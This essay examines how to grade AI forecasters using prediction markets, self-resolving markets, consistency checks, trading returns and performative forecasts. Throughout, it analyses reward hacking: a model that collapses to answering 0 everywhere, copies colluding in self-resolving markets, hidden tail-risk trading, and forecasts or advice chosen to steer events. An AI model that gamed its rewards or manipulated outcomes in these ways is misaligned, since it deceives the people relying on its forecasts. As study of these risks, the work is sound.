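Markets with little trading are also cheap to manipulate. Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* that patchy trading in contracts on financial events gives trades an outsize effect on prices. Quantcha estimates that $30,000 would have bought every No contract on offer in Polymarket's Seahawks market, briefly sending the price to zero. In the interest-paying market on whether JD Vance will win the 2028 election, moving the price by a tenth of a point would have taken about $600,000.

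Prices don't always recover quickly. In a field experiment published in 2025, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi moved the prices in 817 prediction markets by trading at random. The effects had partly faded after 60 days but were still detectable. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to move. A developer could reduce the damage by averaging prices over several weeks and dropping thinly traded markets, but dropping those markets would also remove many of the unusual questions for which prices are most useful.

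A price can also mislead when traders expect the market to record the wrong outcome. When users dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. In March 2025 they decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the Trump administration, although the two governments didn't sign one until the end of April. Traders accused a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its clarification of the rules, but refunded nobody. Traders who foresee such a vote will bet on how it will go, and a model trained on their prices will learn to predict the vote instead of the event.

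### When AI traders set the price

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as professionals on contest questions, so their bets could improve prices, particularly in markets too small to interest people. Whether they do depends largely on what the AI traders learned from. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models AI traders that use the current price as one input and learn from the payouts that follow. Such traders can discover that a price is wrong, which a trader trained to reproduce prices can't do.

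For example, suppose 90% of the weight in a price comes from models that repeat yesterday's price and 10% comes from traders who follow the news. If news raises an event's true chance from 40% to 60%, the price moves to 42% on the first day and reaches only 53% after ten days. The example exaggerates the delay, because informed traders would bet more when the price was far from what the evidence supported. But it shows why a developer shouldn't treat a price as independent evidence if models trained on prices do most of the trading.

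AI traders may also make the same mistakes as one another, since many bots run on a few companies' models. If a model trades in a market whose price is used to grade its forecasts, it could earn a higher reward by moving the price toward its forecast. The developer can prevent this by excluding from grading any market in which its own models trade.

Many useful questions have no public market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes *artificial prediction markets*, simulations in which software agents trade to produce a probability. A developer could run one for any question, but its price can't contain information that none of the agents has.

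### Markets that don't wait for the outcome

Ordinary markets pay traders after the event, which is no use if the event is fifty years away or if nobody will ever be able to verify the answer. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying most traders according to a later trader's forecast:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds some private information and states a probability.
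2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed chance. If the chance is 5%, the average market has 20 forecasts.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Earlier forecasters earn more the further they improved on the forecast just before theirs.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

If r is the last forecast, a forecaster who changed the probability from p₀ to p earns:

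payment = r × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.061 if the final forecast is 70%, and loses 0.041 if it is 45%. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

As in Arun's chain, a forecaster does best by stating their true belief if the later forecasters are honest and better informed. But here the later forecasters also see the report, so a forecaster might exaggerate to pull the last forecast in the same direction. The temptation shrinks as more people add independent information in between, because each report then has less influence on the last one. The flat fee removes the temptation for forecasters too close to the end.

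Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, if enough forecasters at the end get the flat fee, honesty is strictly the best policy for each forecaster as long as everyone else is honest. They also analyze how much a forecaster could gain by lying when the last forecaster isn't far enough away, in which case honesty is only approximately the best policy. Their model assumes that:

- forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment, and know this about each other
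- they all start from the same probabilities before receiving private information, and know that too
- different private information leads to different forecasts, so others can work out what a forecaster knows
- the pieces of private information are independent of each other once the outcome is given

Copies of one language model might satisfy the second assumption better than people do, but the last assumption is harder to satisfy. Suppose ten copies read the same poll, which doubles the odds that Turek will win. If each copy treats the other nine forecasts as independent evidence, it will count the poll ten times and multiply the odds by 1,024 instead of 2. A developer could give each copy different documents, but news stories about one race often repeat the same polls.

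Traders might also manipulate the price. In earlier proposals, the market's final price determined the payments. A trader who wanted a high price could keep buying, and others had no reliable reward for pushing it back down, because no outcome would ever prove them right. Random stopping helps, since a manipulator can't be sure of making the last forecast. If 5 of 100 forecasters are manipulators, the chance that one of them comes last is about 5%. But this protection requires many honest forecasters, and people have less reason to be honest if they know that no real outcome will settle the question.

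*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a critical review, compares a self-resolving market, which pays traders according to its own price, to a bubble, because the contracts have no underlying value. In one case it discusses, researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, but the replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. Those prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. The review points out that this accuracy is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

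Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) are more optimistic in *Self-resolving information markets*. They argue that traders who must coordinate on something will coordinate on the plain meaning of the question, because it is the only thing they can all expect each other to notice. In their laboratory experiment, people traded very similarly in self-resolving and ordinary markets. They present the experiment as a case study, and it is weak evidence of how traders with a strong interest in a particular price would behave. It is also unclear whether AI models would coordinate on the question's meaning after thousands of rounds of training for reward.

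Self-resolving markets belong to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which pay people by comparing their answers with other people's. The simplest version rewards matching answers, but as Srinivasan and colleagues explain, it brings out only what everyone already knows, because someone with unusual evidence does better to keep quiet about it. More elaborate versions reward answers so that honesty is an equilibrium. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If that group is working hard to find the truth, a forecaster can predict its answer well by doing the same. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on methods of this kind as limited and mixed.

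### Penalizing contradictions

Some forecasting errors can be found without knowing the outcome or consulting another forecaster. If a model gives one candidate in a two-person race a 60% chance and the other a 55% chance, at least one number is wrong. Fluri and colleagues proposed tests for such errors in advanced AI models in 2023, and Paleka and colleagues developed them for forecasters in 2024. Lee and colleagues count ten rules in one such set, including negation (an event and its opposite must add up to 100%), paraphrase (rewording a question must not change the answer) and consequence (if one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely).

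Fixing a contradiction can guarantee a better score. Subtracting 7.5 points from each of the two forecasts above makes them 52.5% and 47.5%. The sum of their Brier scores then falls from 0.463 to 0.451 if the first candidate wins, and from 0.563 to 0.551 if the second wins. The total improves by about 0.011 either way, so the developer could safely reward this correction in August.

But a reward for consistency doesn't determine which correction the model makes. The model could satisfy the negation rule equally well by changing its forecasts to 95% and 5% or by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Adding rules excludes more answers, but a forecaster who knows only how often each kind of event happens can still pass them all. Levy notes that a model can game such checks. Consistency is therefore more useful as an addition to an outcome grade than as a replacement for one.

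### A model that answered 0 to everything

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a grade based entirely on agreement among a model's own answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the software treated the most common one as correct. Each answer scored 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't. This can work when a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. A model specialized in mathematics improved on math and science problems with this method.

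A more general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science problems at first but collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every problem. In one example, its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

These were problems with fixed answers rather than forecasts, but any forecasting grade based on agreement has a similar weakness. A model whose copies grade each other could learn to give every event the same probability. The self-resolving market blocks the simplest version of this, because repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. However, its guarantee only covers the case where one forecaster lies while the others stay honest, so it may not hold in training, which changes all copies of a model at once.

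Suppose the market starts at 50%. If honest copies move the forecast to 70% and stop there, their rewards add up to 0.082. If the first copy jumps to 99% and all the others repeat it, the rewards add up to 0.637, nearly eight times as much, even though no copy looked at the evidence. A developer could make this trick less rewarding by including questions that resolve during training and grading those on their outcomes, as long as the model can't tell which questions they are.

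## Investment returns as the grade

Investment returns arrive every trading day, but a month of profit is mostly luck, and a year of profit often is too. A developer could let a model manage a simulated portfolio and reward it each evening for that day's profit. The daily results seem to remove the need for a substitute for the outcome, and the model would have nobody to persuade and no other forecaster to copy.

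### How long a record has to be

The *Sharpe ratio* is a strategy's average yearly excess return divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of that return. "Excess" means above the return on a safe investment such as Treasury bills. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

After T years, the measured average has a standard error of 16%/√T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

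t = Sharpe ratio × √T

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so the strategy needs (1.96/0.5)² = 15.4 years. Even then it would pass only about half the time, and it would need about 31 years to pass four times in five.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 |

Daily prices don't shorten this. With 252 trading days in a year, the average daily excess return is 1/252 of the yearly one, but the daily volatility is 1/√252 of the yearly volatility. Each day is therefore a much noisier observation than a year, and the extra observations only make up for the extra noise. More frequent prices give a better estimate of the volatility, not of the average. (The calculation assumes that one day's return doesn't affect the next. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, shows that even the common habit of multiplying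 a monthly ratio by √12 to get a yearly one isn't valid in general.)

The same noise affects individual rewards. Suppose a model writes two answers, each recommending one share, and the better share has an expected return one percentage point higher over the next quarter. If each share's actual return typically differs from its expected return by 15 points, the better share earns the higher return only about 52% of the time.

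Spreading investments across unrelated bets reduces the time needed to distinguish skill from luck. Ten strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 in ten independent markets would have a combined ratio of about 1.6 and need only a year and a half. But most shares rise and fall together, so a thousand stock picks in the same month provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Decades of past prices would supply more history, but as with any replay of past events, information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

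### Picking the best of many

The 15-year figure applies to one strategy chosen in advance. If a developer tests 20 worthless strategies, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to beat the safe return by a statistically significant margin. With five years of data on each of 45 worthless strategies, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1. To keep the same risk of a false positive when picking the best of 100 strategies, the developer would have to raise the significance threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would then need 48 years of data.

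Training increases the risk of selecting a strategy that was only lucky, because training is itself a search. Each update moves the model toward whatever made money in the training period, and the developer may then choose among many saved versions from several runs. These versions resemble one another, so they amount to fewer independent trials than there are versions, but nobody knows how many fewer. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) criticizes analysts for rarely reporting how many variants they tried, which leaves investors unable to judge the result. It adds that when earlier returns affect later ones, the chosen strategy can be expected to lose money afterward rather than break even.

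### Profits without skill

A manager with no skill can produce an excellent record deliberately, as well as by luck. Suppose a fund sells insurance against a market crash. It collects a premium every year, and each year there is a 10% chance of a crash that wipes it out. The chance of five years without a crash is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

If the premium is fair, the fund earns 11.1% above the safe return in a good year, because $111.10 in nine years out of ten and nothing in the tenth averages $100. So the manager adds no value before fees. Yet out of 100 such managers, each insuring against a different disaster, about 59 would beat the safe return by 11% every year for five years. Their measured volatility would be zero, so their Sharpe ratios would be infinite. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how to get the highest possible ratio using options, which can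 serve as this kind of insurance.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that no contract based solely on returns can attract skilled managers without also attracting unskilled ones. Unskilled managers can capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones, even if investors postpone payment, take back bonuses or impose penalties.

An example shows why penalties fail. A skilled manager can reliably beat the safe return by 11.1% a year, and an unskilled one imitates that record by selling crash insurance. Investors pay the manager $2 million for each good year. To deter the imitator, they also require the manager to keep a deposit in safe assets and forfeit it if the fund collapses.

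- The imitator has a 90% chance of earning $2 million and a 10% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit must be at least $18 million to make the job unattractive.
- The skilled manager could have invested that $18 million personally and earned an extra 11.1%, which is $2 million.

A deposit large enough to deter the imitator therefore costs the skilled manager the whole fee. Foster and Young conclude that changing how managers are paid won't stop such gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

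Unlike an investor hiring a fund manager, an AI developer can penalize ruin as heavily as necessary without driving away skill, because a model in training doesn't put up its own money and can't turn down the job. But the penalty works only if the ruin happens while the developer is still measuring returns. If the risk of ruin is 10% a year, there is a 99% chance that a four-week run will end before ruin occurs.

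### A measure that is harder to game

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming can substantially raise popular measures even when trading is expensive. They also describe a measure that, under certain conditions, an uninformed manager can't expect to improve by gaming. With yearly returns, it is:

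score = ln(average of (1 + x)^(1 − A)) / (1 − A)

Here x is the excess return for a year, and A is a number above 1 that represents how much the investor dislikes risk. Large losses count for much more than equally large gains. Suppose a strategy earns 8% in each of nine years and loses 50% in the tenth. Its average return is 2.2%, but with A set to 3 its score is −7.9%, worse than the zero it would get for holding Treasury bills.

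The measure assumes that investors' attitude to risk has this mathematical form. The evaluator must also choose A so that someone without special information would do best by holding the benchmark, such as a market index. The calculation uses only past returns, so the same strategy would have scored +7.7% after nine good years. The guarantee applies to the average over all possible outcomes, which gives little assurance to a developer who has returns from only one quiet month.

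Whatever the trading strategy, someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1-in-x chance of ever multiplying their money by x. *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* (Foster and Young, 2012) bases its test on this limit. Five years at 11.1% multiplies money by 1.69, and 1/1.69 is 59%, which is exactly the imitator's chance of a clean record. To push that chance below 5%, a manager would have to multiply the investors' money by 20 relative to the safe return, which takes 28 years at 11.1%.

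### What a model learns from short-run profit

A model rewarded for monthly profit could learn to take hidden risks without intending to. If trades that resemble selling crash insurance make money in August, training makes them more common. This can happen even without options. On a prediction market, a model that buys "No" at 95 cents when the event has a 5% chance of happening has an expected profit of zero, but a 60% chance of winning its first ten bets.

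Running more copies doesn't solve this, because ten thousand simulated portfolios trading in the same August all go through a crash or all miss it. Limiting the size of rewards, which developers often do to keep training stable, can add to the problem. If the software counts any loss above 20% as 20%, the strategy that loses half its money every tenth year gets an average reward of 5.2% instead of 2.2%.

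This differs from approval gaming because there is no grader to persuade. The profits are real, and the model may describe its trades honestly. If the reward ignored those descriptions, reading them more skeptically wouldn't help. The developer needs a longer or more varied history, or a check on the positions themselves. Software can calculate how much a portfolio would lose if the market fell by a third, as it did in early 2020, and immediately subtract a penalty from the reward. That check doesn't depend on appearances, but it covers only the disasters that someone thought to include.

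The two problems combine when a developer grades a written investment case before the returns are in. Suppose one case recommends the insurance fund and truthfully reports five years without a loss. Another recommends a fund that has a real advantage but has had two bad years. The first is easier to make convincing, so it probably gets the higher grade in August. In November the developer checks the grades against three months of returns. There is a 97% chance that no crash has happened by then, in which case the returns support the mistaken grade. Training then rewards the model both for choosing the risky fund and for writing a case that says little about the risk.

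### Trading tests of language models

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) let 21 language models manage portfolios for 50 days, with live prices and news. Models that did well on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers, didn't necessarily trade better. Popularity may be unrelated to trading skill, or 50 days may be too few to measure that skill. Fifty trading days are a fifth of a year, so a model would need an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.4 for statistical significance. If the 21 models had no skill and traded independently, the expected ratio of the best one would still be about 4.2.

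*When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, another live contest, which compares complete trading systems as well as the models inside them. It had run for two months at publication, and a record that short would require a ratio of about 4.8. The organizers intend to keep it open, so its evidence should improve with time.

The most informative test replays past markets instead. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models from four companies trade shares in 56 large American companies once every five trading days. The test covered a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Wang then separated each return into the part that came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares, and the remainder, called *alpha*, which might reflect skill.

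None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This alone proves little, because a typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of about 14% or more would have been significant. The average alpha across all runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a useful advantage is unlikely.

Single runs were also a poor way to rank the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

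Wang also scored 9,101 individual purchases and sales. Half of them beat the market over the next five days. When Wang replaced each share with a random one from the same sector on the same day, the models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. A developer could use this comparison in a reward to remove much of the effect of market luck, although it wouldn't reveal a hidden risk that the whole sector shares.

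The models' reasons looked better than their results. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with good news, but the news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with returns over the next five days. When Wang tested two models without any headlines, their returns fell by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. In the ordinary runs of those two models, 29% of decisions cited news as the reason, and a grader who read such a reason in August might well have approved of it.

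The six models were small or mid-size, and Wang gave them no trading strategy, so the results don't show what a stronger system built for forecasting could do. Companies that build such systems report much better results.

### What the forecasting companies claim

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) reports claims from two founders of AI forecasting companies. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a "market-neutral" portfolio, meant to make money whether the market rises or falls. Alexander noted that the second result could be luck but believed both founders.

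The stock-market claim comes from FutureSearch, whose AI forecast the finances of every S&P 500 company in August 2025. FutureSearch built a simulated portfolio that bets on the most undervalued shares and against overvalued ones. FutureSearch (2026) published the following results for this and its other portfolios on 10 and 11 August 2026.

| Portfolio | Money | Started | Result | Bets settled |
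|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 shares | Simulated | August 2025 | +27.5% | Not applicable |
| Kalshi | Simulated | February 2026 | +49.8% | 44 won, 39 lost |
| Kalshi | Real | June 2026 | +5.9% | None |
| Polymarket | Simulated | April 2026 | −19.6% | 24 won, 21 lost |

The S&P 500 index rose 23.5% over the same year, so by August the share portfolio was four points ahead. The portfolio tended to move about half as much as the market, so it wasn't neutral, and some of its gain came from the market's rise. FutureSearch puts its alpha at 10.9%. The published volatilities imply a standard error of about 13 points for that figure, so a portfolio chosen without skill would do at least this well about one year in five. The result leaves out trading commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them.

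FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an alpha of 21% for the same portfolio as of May 2026. A ratio of 3.1 over nine months would pass the usual significance test. By August the portfolio's ratio had fallen to 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51.

The prediction-market results depend on few independent bets. In *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026), FutureSearch describes the first 24 positions on Kalshi and hopes for a clear signal "within a month or two". Four of those positions, with almost a third of the invested money, depended on the same Texas Democratic primary.

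The largest win on FutureSearch's list was a bet against Chong Won-oh in the Seoul mayoral election. The AI gave Chong an 87% chance of winning and the market gave 90%, so "No" looked slightly underpriced at 10 cents. By the AI's forecast, the bet had an expected profit of about $890 and an 87% chance of losing the whole stake. Chong lost, and the bet made $26,609. Training on profit would have given this forecast a large reward, even though its Brier score would have been very bad and only 0.05 better than the market's.

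Luck is a much weaker explanation for the $35 story. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the trader as Theo Summer, who later co-founded the forecasting company Preseen, and puts the final sum at about $1.9 million. (Agarwal is an investor in Preseen.) That is a 54,000-fold gain, so someone making only fair bets would have had at most a 1-in-54,000 chance of it. We heard about Summer because he succeeded, and if 100,000 people had repeatedly bet everything, one or two might have done as well. But Preseen's bot has also won a Metaculus tournament against other bots and another against people, which would be unlikely if Summer had only been lucky.

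A model trained on profit would earn less as its rivals corrected the prices, even if its forecasts stayed as accurate as before. When Alexander asked whether the AI could repeat its gain, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

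## Forecasts and policy advice that change what happens

A *performative forecast* is one whose publication changes the probability of the event. FutureSearch's bet against Chong wasn't one, because it didn't change how people in Seoul voted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, which makes default more likely. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only if forecasts have no such effect. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and a 1956 paper by McCarthy stated it explicitly.

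### A forecast that helps itself come true

Suppose investors read a model's forecast of whether a startup will complete its next round of fundraising. If the model publishes a probability of p, the true probability becomes 0.3 + 0.6p. Only one forecast is still accurate after investors have read it:

p = 0.3 + 0.6p, so p = 0.75

The expected Brier score for any forecast simplifies to 0.3 − 0.2p², where lower is better.

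| Published forecast | True probability after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.138 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Even after a forecast of 100% has influenced investors, the event's probability is only 90%, so the forecast is ten points too high. It still scores much better than the accurate forecast of 75%, because near-certain events are easier to predict and, in this case, that advantage outweighs the penalty for exaggerating.

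This exaggeration happens to help the startup, but the score can also reward forecasts that make a disaster more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted, but the AI gets the best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected score of 0.054, which is better than the 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%.

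Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate in some cases where the forecast affects the event. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, the error depends on how strong that effect is. If each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.4 points to the true probability, the best-scoring forecast can be off by 20 points. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, where forecasts affected the outcome in randomly chosen ways, and found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. These were toy models, and nobody knows how strongly real AI forecasts affect events.

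For yes-or-no questions, developers can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they want, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the rule has to penalize the same small mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

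### When training rewards influence

Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the outcomes that followed its last published forecasts. In the startup example, a first forecast of 30% leads to a true rate of 48%. The retrained model publishes 48%, which leads to 58.8%, and each further round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 75%. They prove that retraining converges if the scoring formula is suitably curved and outcomes don't react too strongly to forecasts. Otherwise it may never converge. If publishing a probability p of a traffic jam makes the true probability 1 − p, because drivers avoid the road, the forecasts could alternate between 20% and 80% forever.

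Reinforcement learning can favor either the accurate forecast or the influential one, depending on how the developer compares answers. Suppose the model writes two answers about startups like this one, 75% and 95%. If each answer goes to the investors of a different startup, the expected scores are 0.1875 and 0.1195, so training favors the exaggeration. Now suppose the developer publishes one of the two answers at random and grades both on what then happens to the same startup:

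- If investors read the 75% answer, that answer has the better expected score by 0.04.
- If they read the 95% answer, the true probability becomes 87%, and the 95% answer is better by 0.008.

On average the 75% answer is ahead by 0.016, so training favors it. Making the event more predictable raises both answers' scores, so comparing them cancels much of the benefit. GRPO makes this kind of comparison when it subtracts the group's average reward. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes the same idea as a competition in which each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. When several forecasts would be accurate, as in the bank example, the comparison doesn't determine which one the model will settle on.

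Replay removes the reward for influence, since a forecast written today can't affect last year's fundraising. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a safety proposal on a similar principle. Their predictor would learn from a fixed dataset and never be rewarded for the effects of its published predictions. They prove that training is then unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm in pursuit of hidden goals, under assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are.

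Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data could still start choosing influential forecasts after release, once it has information that people act on its forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test for this. The developer tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks what experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The developer then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments only when told that people will follow its answer, it may be choosing a future that is easy to predict.

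### Forecasts that nobody reads

A developer can prevent a forecast from influencing events by keeping it private, but then nobody can use it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a compromise in which the system randomly withholds some answers from everyone and rewards the model only for those. The model gains nothing by influencing readers, because it earns no reward for answers that anyone reads. If the system withholds one answer in 20, the developer needs 20 times as many questions to get the same number of rewards.

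The model also learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. In an experiment in the same paper, an AI predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. Suppose a company would earn $10 million if nobody read the forecast. The trained model should predict $10 million, but publishing that number raises the profit to $13 million. A published forecast would have to be $17.5 million to be accurate.

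A warning can change the outcome it predicts, so the forecasts most useful for grading are often the ones nobody read. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a dam will fail this winter, and the city repairs it in time. An ordinary Brier score would penalize that warning by 0.64. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the related point that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can prevent from coming true. Grading only withheld warnings avoids this penalty, but in some cases it means nobody hears that the dam is about to fail.

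Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast, because anyone who reads the answer is not in that world. Asking what will happen once people have read the forecast avoids this problem, but that question can have several correct answers. In Heitzig's example, a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% for a startup's success would be correct once people had read it, so the AI has to choose one and thereby influence the startup's chance of success. Arun describes a fictional case with higher stakes, in which several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model predicts that most will speed up, and they all do, because each reads the forecast and decides it can't risk falling behind.

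Heitzig proposes that the AI report a range set by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice about what to report. In simple cases, one end of the range is the probability if the AI gives no information, and the other is the forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly. If the first startup had a 50% chance without any forecast, the answer would be 50% to 75%. This is hard to use in training because, as Heitzig notes, it is difficult to reward honest ranges with proper scoring rules.

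### Advice about options that nobody tries

Another way to separate a forecast from its effects is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. A city council could ask what will happen to burglaries if it cuts the police budget by a tenth, and what will happen if it doesn't change the budget. The forecasts could affect burglaries mainly through the council's decision, which each question takes as given. But the council will adopt only one option, so the forecast for the other can't be scored.

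Suppose a model estimates that burglaries have a 50% chance of rising if the council keeps the budget and a 70% chance if the council cuts it. The council will choose the option with the lower probability of a rise.

| | Honest advice | Misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rise if the budget stays | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of a rise after a cut | 70% | 70% |
| Council's choice | Keep the budget | Cut the budget |
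| Expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The false 80% forecast doesn't lower the model's score, because the council cuts the budget and that question is voided. The 70% forecast is honest and is scored as usual. A model with any incentive to bring about a budget cut could therefore do so without hurting its record. In this case the misleading advice even improves the expected score, because the result of a cut is easier to predict. Training could therefore teach the model to discourage options with uncertain results, even though it has no preference about policing.

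Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that the problem is general. If a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single adviser will reveal which option is best.

Hudson shows that competition can help here too. Suppose a second adviser honestly reports 50% and 70%, and the council trusts the more favorable forecast for each option. The council keeps the budget, so the first adviser's forecast of 80% is now scored. Its expected penalty is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the honest adviser, so lying leaves it with the worse expected score. Hudson proves that with at least two advisers, the council always chooses the best option once no adviser can gain by changing its forecasts.

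The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the method with small neural networks that forecast the results of eight options in an artificial world. Networks trained without competition learned to steer decisions toward predictable options, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving, whereas they kept improving with competition. But two copies of a language model may share the same false belief about keeping the budget. If both forecast 80%, the council will cut the budget, and the error will go uncorrected because no one will see what happens when the budget is kept.

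### Leaving the choice partly to chance

The older remedy is to give every option some chance of happening. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, developed it in 2011 for markets in which traders forecast the effects of several options before someone chooses one. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters give a probability for each option.
2. The decision-maker draws the option at random, giving the preferred one a high chance and every other one at least a small chance.
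3. When the outcome arrives, each forecaster's score for the chosen option is divided by the chance that option had of being drawn.

Suppose the council gives its preferred option a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. The division exactly cancels those chances:

expected score = 0.9 × (preferred option's score ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (other option's score ÷ 0.1)

The result is the sum of the two options' expected scores, whichever option the council prefers. Honest advice scores 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, and the misleading advice scores 0.34 + 0.21 = 0.55. Steering the council no longer improves the score, and the false 80% worsens it by 0.09.

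Chen and colleagues prove that this guarantee requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. If the unwanted option has a 1% chance, its scores are multiplied by 100 when it is chosen. Someone paying forecasters by these scores could face enormous losses, and a developer using them as rewards would get very noisy updates. Capping the rewards would bring back the incentive to mislead. Collecting 400 outcomes for options with a 1% chance would also take about 40,000 decisions.

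Governments and firms rarely accept such lotteries because they have to carry out the result. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager choosing between two software developers would sometimes have to hire the one expected to finish late, which they call "simply not credible behavior". A council would find it even harder to tell voters that it cut the police budget because of a random draw. If forecasters expect the council to ignore an unwelcome draw, they have no reason to be honest about the option it is unlikely to choose. The rule also gives disastrous options some chance of being chosen, unless the council excludes them before asking for forecasts.

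### Trials and early indicators

A randomized trial makes the lottery easier to accept by spreading it over many places. Suppose 40 towns agree to take part, and a random draw decides which 20 cut their police budgets for a year. Both options then produce outcomes, and no forecast can influence which towns cut their budgets. The difference in burglaries between the two groups also estimates the effect of the cuts, which one city's statistics can't show.

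A developer can use finished trials for replay, but trials exist only for policies that someone was willing and able to test. A country can't, for example, give half its people a different central bank. Even a trial that cut police budgets in some towns could mislead if burglars moved to those towns, since they would have no reason to move if every town made the same cut.

Trials still take time, so a developer might grade forecasts on an early indicator, such as burglaries in the first three months. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores a related use of substitute outcomes, to avoid choosing at random. The substitute must then be observable whichever option the council adopts. Piloting each option in a few districts for three months before the vote could provide such a substitute, and the vote would then not affect which forecasts were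 scored.

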